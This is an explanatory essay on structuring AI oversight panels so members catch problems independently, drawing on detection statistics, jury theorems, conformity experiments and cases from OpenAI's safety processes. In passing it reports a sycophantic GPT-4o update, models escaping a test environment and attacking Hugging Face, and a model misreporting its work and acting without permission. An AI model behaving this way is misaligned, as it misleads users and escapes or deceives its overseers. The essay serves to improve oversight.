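# How to structure multi-person AI oversight panels so that members detect problems independently

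## What AI oversight panels do, and where a doubt can be lost

An AI oversight panel is a group of people whose separate judgments a developer or regulator uses to find problems in an AI system. The reason to use several people is that each will miss some problems, but they may not all miss the same ones. How often they miss different problems depends a good deal on how the panel is set up, such as who sees which evidence, who speaks first, and what happens when only one member objects.

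### Three kinds of panel

A review board weighs evidence about a model and advises or decides on its training, release or use. For example, testers might find that a new model gives a novice useful help with a known pathogen, and engineers might build filters that block most such requests. A board of eight senior staff would then read a report on this work and judge whether the filters are good enough for release. Such a board hears only a few large cases, and other people gather nearly all the evidence.

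A red team is a group of people who try to make a model fail in order to find its flaws. A team of five might spend a week trying to trick a coding agent into sending a customer's private files to an outside address. They have to invent their own test cases, so what they find depends on what they think to try.

Members of a labelling group rate or classify model outputs, and developers use these labels to train or test models. For example, three raters might each read the same 1,000 answers to health questions and mark every answer that encourages someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor.

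Because the labelling task has a fixed list of cases, it is the easiest place to pin down the vocabulary of detection. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 answers really contain the bad advice. That share, 2%, is the base rate. A rater who marks one of the 20 scores a hit, and a rater who passes over one of them scores a miss. Marking one of the 980 harmless answers is a false alarm. Now take a fairly careful rater who catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly marks 5% of the harmless ones. She produces 16 hits, 4 misses and 49 false alarms, so only 16 of her 65 flags, about a quarter, point at a real problem. With base rate $b$, hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the chance that a flag is right is

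$$\frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f}$$

When problems are rare, even a good rater will seem to raise too many false alarms, and the people who receive her flags may learn to discount them.

These rates are much harder to measure for the other panels. A red team can check a suspected failure by running the attack again, which makes false alarms easy to rule out, but it can't calculate its hit rate because it doesn't know how many failures it missed. A review board that blocks a release never learns whether the release would have caused harm.

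A member's private judgment is what he or she thinks before learning what the others think. Most of the trouble with panels arises when a member's private judgment is a hit but the panel's judgment is a miss.

### Unnoticed, unspoken, uncounted

A panel can let a real problem through in three ways. First, nobody may notice it, for example when all five red-teamers attack an agent through its chat window but the vulnerability is in how it reads email. Second, someone may notice it but not say so, like a board member who thinks a filter was tested too little but assumes the biologist on the board would have objected if it mattered. Third, someone may report it, but the process gives the report no weight, as when one of three raters marks an answer as dangerous and the panel records it as safe by majority vote.

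The panel catches a problem only if all three steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 60% chance that at least one member notices a given flaw, a 70% chance that someone who noticed speaks up, and a 50% chance that the remark then affects the result. The panel would catch the flaw 21% of the time. If adding reviewers raised the chance of noticing to 90%, the panel would still catch it only about 32% of the time. Even if someone always noticed the flaw, the panel would catch it only 35% of the time.

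The remedies also differ. More varied reviewers help when nobody notices a problem, but do little when someone has a doubt and keeps it private. Anonymous reporting channels are meant for that second case. Neither remedy helps when someone reports a doubt but too few members share it to meet the voting threshold. Letting every doubt veto a decision wouldn't work either, because most of the careful rater's flags above were false alarms.

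The three are hard to tell apart afterwards because neither an unnoticed problem nor an unspoken doubt appears in the minutes. Only an uncounted doubt, which someone voiced and others overrode, leaves a record. Public cases of panel failure therefore probably over-represent uncounted doubts, so they are not good evidence that silence is rare.

### How companies arrange their review boards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) contains the rules for the company's main review board. The rules cover the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

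In outline, OpenAI staff run a set of evaluations on a model and compile the results into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to read them. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or asks for deeper research first. A model over the threshold also has a Safeguards Report, and the group can find the safeguards sufficient, request more evidence about them, or recommend stronger ones. The group's recommendation then goes to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

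A doubt can be lost at each stage of this process. The advisory group mostly sees what staff put into the two reports, although it may ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence. The leadership appoints the members and the chair for renewable one-year terms, so members advise the people who decide whether they stay. That might make members hesitate to object, though there is no public evidence either way. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. The appendix on decision-making contains no voting rule and no procedure for recording a minority view, though OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning. The leadership can also act without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as the framework puts it. The group is advisory, and a member's objection stops a release only if the chair, the leadership or the board acts on it.

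Employees outside the group can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework through a separate company policy on raising concerns.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was still in use in September 2026, but probably not for much longer. In August, the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal duties in California and the European Union. It applies alongside the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a further framework, for safety during training,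 as work in progress.

OpenAI has also reorganized the people who prepare the evidence. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Both sides agree that separate leaders now handle subjects such as cyber and biological risk, and OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin concluded that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. If so, Jain and the advisory group have to combine the evidence themselves, and fewer people are in a position to notice a concern that only makes sense when two subjects are considered together.

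Anthropic relies more visibly on written argument. It publishes Risk Reports in which it explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why, and outsiders review parts of them. In August 2026, according to Axios, the company maintained that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. A written argument lets many more people look for flaws, but only in what it includes. If a company leaves awkward examples out of the public version of such a report, people who read only that version cannot notice what those examples would have shown. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect members of its board of directors. This gives them a say in who governs the company, but it does not put them on the panel that examines a model.

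### Two people by law

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act will require something like a panel in one narrow setting, remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches a face in a crowd to a name on a list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not cover uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027.

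The counting rule here is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's. If the problem to detect is a wrong match, one verifier's doubt is enough to block action, even if nobody else takes up the objection. But a mistaken doubt also blocks action on a correct match. The article uses the word "separately" but does not expressly forbid the second verifier from seeing the first one's answer. A second verifier who glances at a colleague's "confirmed" and agrees adds very little.

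### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a lost doubt at an AI company involves an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day. The details here and below come from OpenAI's own post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), so they are one party's account, though one that reflects poorly on the company.

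OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users on the new version with those of users on the old one, people seemed to like the new version.

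OpenAI also has experienced model designers talk to each new model and judge how it comes across, to catch what the measurements miss. It informally calls this a "vibe check". None of these expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some worried more about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

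OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The doubt was lost mainly at the counting stage. Some testers had noticed something and said so, but whoever made the decision knew this and still went with the numbers. The testers had also noticed the problem only in part. "Slightly off" is much vaguer than "this model praises bad plans", which would have been easy to test and harder to dismiss.

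This case is not evidence of conformity, in which people shift their stated views towards the group's view because the group holds it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that testers softened or withheld a remark after hearing their colleagues. The company does not report how many testers there were, how many thought the model seemed off, or whether they discussed their impressions with each other.

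The flags alone do not clearly show that it was unreasonable to overrule the testers. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious flaw in its behaviour, and that testers call 60% of the flawed updates "off" but also 20% of the sound ones. (OpenAI has published no such figures.) By the formula above, an update that testers call "off" has a 25% chance of a serious flaw, up from 10%. That justifies a closer look, but a manager could still launch in good conscience if other evidence lowered that figure.

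The A/B test could hardly do that. Good results count against a flaw only if a flawed model would have scored worse, and there is little reason to expect users to mark down a model for flattering them. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The update had also introduced a training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company's A/B tests included thumbs ratings among their measures, so OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of feedback it then used to test it. If users like a flattering model just as much as a sound one, the good A/B result should not change the 25%.

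The most important change OpenAI promised was to treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision. To catch more problems, it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It did not say how many testers would need to have doubts, or how strong those doubts would need to be, to stop a launch.

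The Safety Advisory Group would have been little help. The current version of its rules was ten days old when the update went out, and a flattering chatbot falls outside the three areas of danger they cover. A company can have a formal board for catastrophic risks but no panel responsible for hearing a particular complaint.

### OpenAI's halts in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI held back some of its own work. Some of its models had earlier broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the higher of the two thresholds in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a late stage of training,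 for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Some Astra work that met stricter security requirements continued. In September OpenAI announced plans to make Astra available soon, with tighter limits on the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI's rule for handling alerts is especially relevant to panel design. Automated monitors now watch training runs in which a capable model uses tools, and they page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A doubt therefore stops the work unless someone refutes it, whereas in April 2025 a doubt needed support from the measurements before it could stop anything. The rule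 is practical when a pause is short and reversible, but it would be much more disruptive if it applied to every tester who finds a model slightly off.

A second halt followed in September, when OpenAI scrapped the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The researchers' concerns counted in this case, but the model's poor results on alignment tests also supported them. The situation in April 2025 was harder because a few experts were uneasy while the measured results were good.

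OpenAI made both decisions itself. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave the company credit for the September decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that outsiders need some way to find out how such decisions are made. OpenAI's August post, for example, does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or indicate whether any of its members disagreed.

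## Independence: what it means and how much it adds to detection

Two reviewers are conditionally independent if, to someone who already knows whether a case contains a problem, one reviewer's judgment reveals nothing further about the other's. Write $Y=1$ for a case with a problem, $Y=0$ for a harmless one, and $X_i=1$ when reviewer $i$ flags the case. The definition then requires, for both values of $y$,

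$$P(X_1=1,\,X_2=1\mid Y=y)=P(X_1=1\mid Y=y)\;P(X_2=1\mid Y=y)$$

In a larger panel the probabilities have to multiply in the same way for every subset of members.

The definition holds $Y$ fixed because good reviewers often agree simply by being right, which is no cause for concern. Suppose two raters are like the careful one in the health-answers example, each with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and the base rate is again 2%. Each flags 6.5% of all answers. But if the first rater has flagged an answer, the second has a 23% chance of flagging it too, because the first flag makes it likelier that the answer is bad.

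Comparing the bad answers that two raters miss can show whether their mistakes are independent. If each rater misses four out of 20 bad answers, independent raters would have 0.8 misses in common on average. If they miss the same four, the second rater has caught nothing that the first didn't. This check needs a set of answers already known to be bad. With only 20, independent raters would share two or more misses about one time in six, so two shared misses would be weak evidence of dependence.

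### Separate, disinterested and diverse reviewers

Reviewers who don't talk to each other are not necessarily independent, though people often assume they are. Suppose two board members never speak, but both read the developer's summary of each model. In 30% of flawed models the summary leaves out the flaw, and neither member can find it. In the other 70%, each member spots the flaw 80% of the time. Each therefore catches 56% of flaws and misses 44%. But if one member misses a flaw, the chance that the other misses it too is 75%, because a miss makes it more likely that the summary left the flaw out. The two members therefore don't meet the definition of independence. Together they catch 67% of flaws, whereas two independent reviewers who each caught 56% would together catch 81%.

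*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives a similar example. At the end of 2007, a government asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming and prevents them from communicating. They all still read the same public figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are. They may also share a theory about how certain investments move together, and even the weather could make them wrong together if it gives them all headaches. Philosophers call such influences common causes. Once these are held fixed, the remaining errors are independent. In the board example, the two members are independent given both the truth and the contents of the summary. Keeping them further apart would therefore achieve nothing, but changing what they read would help, for example by giving one of them the raw test transcripts.

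In auditing and corporate governance, "independent" usually means having nothing to gain from the result. That is valuable in itself, but it is different from making unrelated errors. Five unpaid outside academics who all rely on the developer's own evaluations will tend to miss the same problems. Two employees who both want the model released could make nearly unrelated mistakes if one reads logs and the other interviews testers. A stake that makes every member equally lenient on every case lowers their hit rates without correlating their errors. It correlates their errors when the pressure varies, for instance if everyone is strict in a quiet month and lenient in the week before a launch.

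Diversity is the closest thing to independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who use different information and reason in different ways tend to make less correlated judgments, even when they are equally accurate. But panels usually recruit for differences that are easier to see, such as profession, nationality or gender. A chemist, a lawyer and a psychologist may all trust the same flawed benchmark. Raters from different countries might well notice different insults in a model's answers, but I expect their differences to help much less if the flaw is in how an agent handles email attachments.

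### What each extra reviewer adds

If a reviewer notices a given problem with probability $p$, she misses it with probability $1-p$. When $n$ reviewers are conditionally independent, they all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one of them notices is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, the chance that everyone misses a problem is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. The panel therefore notices about 83% of problems, compared with 30% for each member alone.

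Now suppose the reviewers share a blind spot that hides 40% of problems from all of them, and each independently catches half of the rest. Each still catches 30% overall, so you can't tell this panel from the first one by individual hit rates alone. But $n$ reviewers together now catch only $0.6\times(1-0.5^n)$ of all problems.

| Reviewers | Independent, 30% each | With the blind spot, 30% each |
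|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 58.1% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 59.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 60% |

Doubling the second panel from five to ten people raises its hit rate by less than two percentage points. Replacing one of the five can raise it far more. Suppose the replacement is a specialist who catches half of the problems the others can't see but none of the ones they can. Her own hit rate is only 20%, the lowest on the panel, so a manager who chose reviewers by individual hit rate would reject her. Yet she raises the panel's hit rate from 58% to 76%.

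These figures measure only the chance that at least one reviewer notices a problem. If the panel acts on any single flag, false alarms increase by the same formula. Five independent reviewers, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will together flag 23% of harmless cases at least once. How many flags the panel should require before acting is therefore a separate choice.

### Programs that failed together

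How much shared blind spots matter depends on how often people who work separately have them. The best-known test comes from N-version programming, a software engineering method in which several programmers write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. The idea dates from 1978, and people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models write code cheaply, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The method works best if the versions fail independently.

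Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

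Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, this would have happened on about 127 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The students had varied backgrounds. Some had degrees in mathematics, biology or astronomy, and the group's computing experience ranged from none to more than ten years. Their programs still shared faults, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other students.

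Two of the shared faults show how this happens. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either fault. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, and that compilers and tests may remove unusual mistakes but leave common ones.

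The second explanation raises a concern for AI oversight. By the time a review board sees a model, the developer's staff have usually tested it and fixed what they found. The remaining problems may disproportionately be ones that people like them overlook, and a board with similar habits would overlook them too.

The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of inaccuracy. Writing a program is also different from looking for flaws in someone else's model, so there is no reason to expect the same tenfold excess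 on a review board. But reviewers who work separately will probably still find the same things difficult, as the programmers did.

Measuring the excess on a real board would be hard. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failure for software that must be extremely reliable. A board that judges a few models a year has a similar problem, because there will be very few joint misses and the board may never learn of them.

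### The effective number of judges

When reviewers give scores, there is a simple measure of what correlation costs. Suppose each of $n$ reviewers rates how dangerous a model is, and each rating equals the true value plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the errors have an average correlation of $r$, the variance of the panel's average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ fully independent ratings would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

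$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r=0.25$, five reviewers are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 3.1. The equivalent number stays below $1/r$, which is four here, however many reviewers the panel adds. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine AI judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

The effective number of reviewers describes the information in an average. It is not a detection probability, and using it in the detection formula can give the wrong answer. In the blind-spot panel, any two reviewers both catch 15% of problems, compared with 9% if they were independent. Their correlation is therefore $0.06/0.21$, or about 0.29, so the five reviewers have an effective number of 2.33.

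Another hypothetical panel of five also has 30% hit rates. On two-sevenths of the problems, four members copy the fifth, and on the rest all five judge independently. The correlation is again 0.29 and the effective number 2.33, but this panel catches 68% of problems, compared with 58% for the blind-spot panel. The detection formula with 2.33 reviewers gives 56%, which matches neither. The accuracy of an average depends on how pairs of reviewers err together, but detection depends on how often all of them miss the same problem, which the pairwise correlations don't determine.

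In signal detection theory, a reviewer's sensitivity, $d'$, is the gap between her typical impression of a real problem and her typical impression of a harmless case, measured in units of the random variation in her impressions. If a group's members are equally sensitive and their errors are equally correlated, the group has a sensitivity of $d'\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$ when it combines their impressions as well as possible, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of members. Five independent members would be 2.2 times as sensitive as one, but only 1.6 times as sensitive if their errors had a correlation of 0.25.

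Sorkin, Hays and West (2001), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of Group Decision Making*, tested a model of this type on groups doing a visual detection task. The groups behaved much as the model predicted, but larger groups fell further short of the best possible performance. The researchers traced this to members putting less effort into their own judgments, and did not find that the groups combined those judgments badly.

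If the same thing happens on oversight panels, adding people raises $n$ but lowers $p$. Three independent reviewers with 30% hit rates catch 66% of problems. If the panel grows to five and everyone relaxes a little, so that hit rates fall to 20%, it catches 67%. A laboratory task with clear signals most resembles the work of a labelling group. Members of a review board may be more motivated, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

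### The Condorcet jury theorem

The classic argument for large panels is about majority votes. The French mathematician Condorcet published it in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, $n$, choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each person is right with the same probability $p>\tfrac12$, whichever answer is correct. Their votes are conditionally independent, and each person votes for the answer he or she believes. The probability that the majority is right is then

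$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of members, $n$, and approaches 1. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of five 68% and a majority of eleven 75%. For 100,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time, Dietrich and Spiekermann put the probability at about 0.99999999987. No real crowd is that reliable, so at least one of the two premises must usually fail.

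One premise is that a correct answer exists and doesn't depend on the vote. This is reasonable when a labelling group decides whether a response tells someone to stop taking a medicine. It holds less clearly when a board decides whether safeguards are "good enough", because members may agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about elections, where voters may not be answering the same question. A board can reduce this problem by voting on a narrower question, such as whether a novice could get past the filters within a week.

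The competence premise, that each member is right more than half the time, is doubtful for the problems that matter most here. Reviewers who notice 30% of problems are wrong 70% of the time when there is a problem, even if they are nearly always right about harmless cases. If five such reviewers are independent and vote by majority, they catch only 16% of problems, about half of what one of them would catch alone, and adding more members lowers that share further. The same five would catch 83% if one flag were enough, so the voting threshold matters a great deal.

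Members also don't need to be equally competent. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) proved in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that very large groups do well as long as their members' average competence exceeds one half. But weak members can make a small panel less accurate. If one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time. The panel would do better to let the strongest reviewer decide alone, provided it knew who that was.

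Of the assumptions behind Condorcet's jury theorem, independence has attracted the most criticism. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the theorem can still hold when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation is low enough. If five members are each right 70% of the time and vote independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. If they all copy one member on a quarter of cases, the majority is right 80% of the time, which is still better than one person. Even a very large panel of this kind would be right only 92.5% of the time, because on the copied cases it is no better than the member whom everyone copies.

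Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, found a similar limit on accuracy even when jurors don't copy each other. In their model, jurors interpret the same evidence separately. As the jury grows, its majority converges on the best reading of that evidence, which can still be wrong, for instance if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. The jury's accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and goes no higher. If a developer's report on a flawed model is misleading one time in ten, even a very large board will miss about one flaw in ten.

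The theorem fails even when each kind of case is considered separately, with the evidence and other common causes fixed. The votes are then independent, but most people are wrong on some kinds of case, which violates the competence premise. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which members are right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A single member is right 74% of the time. A huge group is right only half the time, because its majority is almost certain to get the hard problems wrong. Five members, a realistic size for a board, are also right 74% of the time, so they do no noticeably better or worse than one.

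Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem replaces the competence premise with a weaker one, roughly that members more often face a problem they find easy than one they find hard to the same degree. Larger groups then do at least as well as smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off at the share of problems that are easy plus half the share that are borderline. If 80% of the problems are easy and the rest are hard, accuracy levels off at 80%. Better evidence or training can raise that limit by making hard problems easy, even if it makes the members more alike.

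The last premise, that people vote for what they believe, went largely unexamined until the 1990s. Work beginning with Austen-Smith and Banks in 1996 showed that this premise can be false even when every member wants the right answer. Under majority rule, a member's vote changes the result only if the others are evenly split. A member who reasons strategically will therefore consider what she could infer about the case from an even split, and that inference may outweigh her own evidence. Members of a review board may also vote against their private judgment for more ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to be the only one who objects.

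## Conformity and silence: why people do not report what they see

A board member who doesn't want to be the only objector may vote to approve a model that she privately doubts. People conform in this way when they move their stated judgment towards the group's because it is the group's. Conformity does the most damage when the only person who noticed a problem conforms.

### Approval, evidence and learning

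*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two reasons people go along with others. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, for instance to avoid ridicule, and someone who conforms for this reason alone says things she doesn't believe. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality, so someone influenced in this way alone believes what she says. In practice the two usually occur together.

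Informational influence can be reasonable. Suppose the careful rater from the health-answers example flags an answer, which then has about a 25% chance of being bad. She learns that two equally careful colleagues passed it. If all three judged independently, the chance falls to about 1.4%, and she is right to change her mind. If one colleague copied the other, it falls only to about 6%. Learning from colleagues is justified to the extent that their judgments add information she lacks. She is conforming if she drops the flag mainly because she is outnumbered, without asking how the others reached their view.

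Even when a reader is justified in changing her mind, the panel can lose information if she also changes her label. Whoever combines the labels then sees three passes and can't tell that one reader was worried. This kind of rational imitation can hide a good deal of evidence, as the next section explains. Much less is lost when a colleague gives her a reason, for example that the answer tells the patient to see a doctor first. In that case the flag was a mistake, and she can withdraw it without depriving anyone of evidence.

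### Asch's lines

The best-known experiments on conformity used a task with an obvious right answer. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) sat seven to nine male students in a classroom and asked them to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. All but one of the students were working for him. In 12 of the 18 rounds they unanimously gave a wrong answer, and the real subject, who sat near the end of the row, heard it before he spoke. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch. Without this pressure, people made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

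The 123 real subjects accepted the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did, and some did nearly every time. In interviews afterwards, some said they had quickly concluded that the majority was right. Others hadn't wanted to spoil the experiment, or thought the disagreement revealed a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Many suspected that the rest were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway.

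Errors rose as the majority grew to three people, but larger majorities added little. Subjects made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, 31.8% against three and 31.2% against 15. A panel of four can therefore put nearly as much pressure on its lone doubter as a much larger one.

When one other person in the room gave correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors as they did without an ally. Dissenters who gave wrong answers also helped. In one version, the majority chose a moderately wrong line and a lone dissenter chose a worse one, and the subjects' errors fell to 9%. When the dissenter's answer was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority's, the majority's effect fell by only about a third.

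Asch also tested what happens when a subject loses an ally. When a partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, the subject's errors rose to about the level of subjects who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

On an oversight panel, a member who voices a doubt may therefore free others to voice quite different doubts, even if hers is wrong. If she drops it under questioning, the other doubters may be as isolated as before. Asch's subjects believed their partner was sincere, so a critic who everyone knows is playing a role might help less.

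### Why the subjects gave way

Deutsch and Gerard repeated the experiment with 101 students at New York University to separate the two kinds of influence. Each subject was grouped with what appeared to be three other subjects, who gave the same wrong answer 24 times. In the anonymous version, partitions separated the subjects, who answered by pressing buttons and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. In some versions, subjects wrote their own answers on an unsigned sheet before learning the others'.

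| Situation | Average number of times subjects followed the wrong answer, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Face to face, own answer written down first | 1.67 |
| Anonymous, own answer written down first | 1.37 |

In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, anonymity reduced conformity only slightly. They thought the remaining errors arose partly because subjects treated the others' answers as evidence. But many subjects hadn't realised that nobody could identify their answers, so full anonymity would probably reduce conformity more than the experiment found.

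The most surprising result is that subjects copied errors twice as often with a group prize as without one, even though every wrong answer made their group less likely to win. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling obligated to the others. A company that pays a labelling team a bonus for its joint accuracy could get the same result if the raters can see each other's labels.

Writing an answer on paper first had the largest effect, even though subjects kept the sheet and threw it away afterwards. When they wrote on a pad and erased the answer each time, they still made 3.90 errors. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that people writing on paper felt that others might see their answers. If so, a note that nobody will read protects a judgment less well than a lasting record.

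### Replications and payment

Asch's 36.8% is somewhat high compared with later results. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants in all. On average, subjects followed the majority's wrong answer 29% of the time, or 25% in studies that used Asch's exact lines and live confederates. Individual studies ranged from 0% to 60%. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries whose cultures put more weight on the group.

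One result fits poorly with the view that people conform mainly to avoid disapproval. Bond and Smith expected less conformity when the majority would never learn the subject's answer, but found no significant difference. Only 14 of the 133 experiments hid the answer, so Bond and Smith could have missed a modest effect.

A more recent replication suggests that the basic result from the 1950s still holds. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, placed each of 210 subjects at the University of Bern with five confederates. Subjects who were paid only a flat 20 Swiss francs for taking part followed the wrong answer 33% of the time. Those who also earned one franc for each correct answer had an error rate of 25%. The same groups then answered five political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. The share of subjects who said yes was on average 38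 percentage points higher when all the confederates said yes than when they all said no.

Rewards larger than a franc might reduce errors further, but on a hard task they might increase them. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues in which subjects had to identify people they had seen earlier. A cash incentive roughly halved conformity, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was difficult. The sample was small, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who badly wants to be right will trust her own eyes if she can see clearly and rely on other people if she can't. Telling a review board how much depends on its decision might therefore make uncertain members defer more.

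### The smoke-filled room

Asch's subjects had to answer in every round, so they couldn't stay silent. It is easier for an engineer who sees an odd command in an agent's log to say nothing, because nobody has asked her a question, the command may be harmless, and nobody will know she noticed it unless she speaks up.

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a wall vent and watched for up to six minutes. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Other students sat with two people working for the researchers, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and carried on writing. Only 10% of these students reported it, while the rest coughed, rubbed their eyes and kept working.

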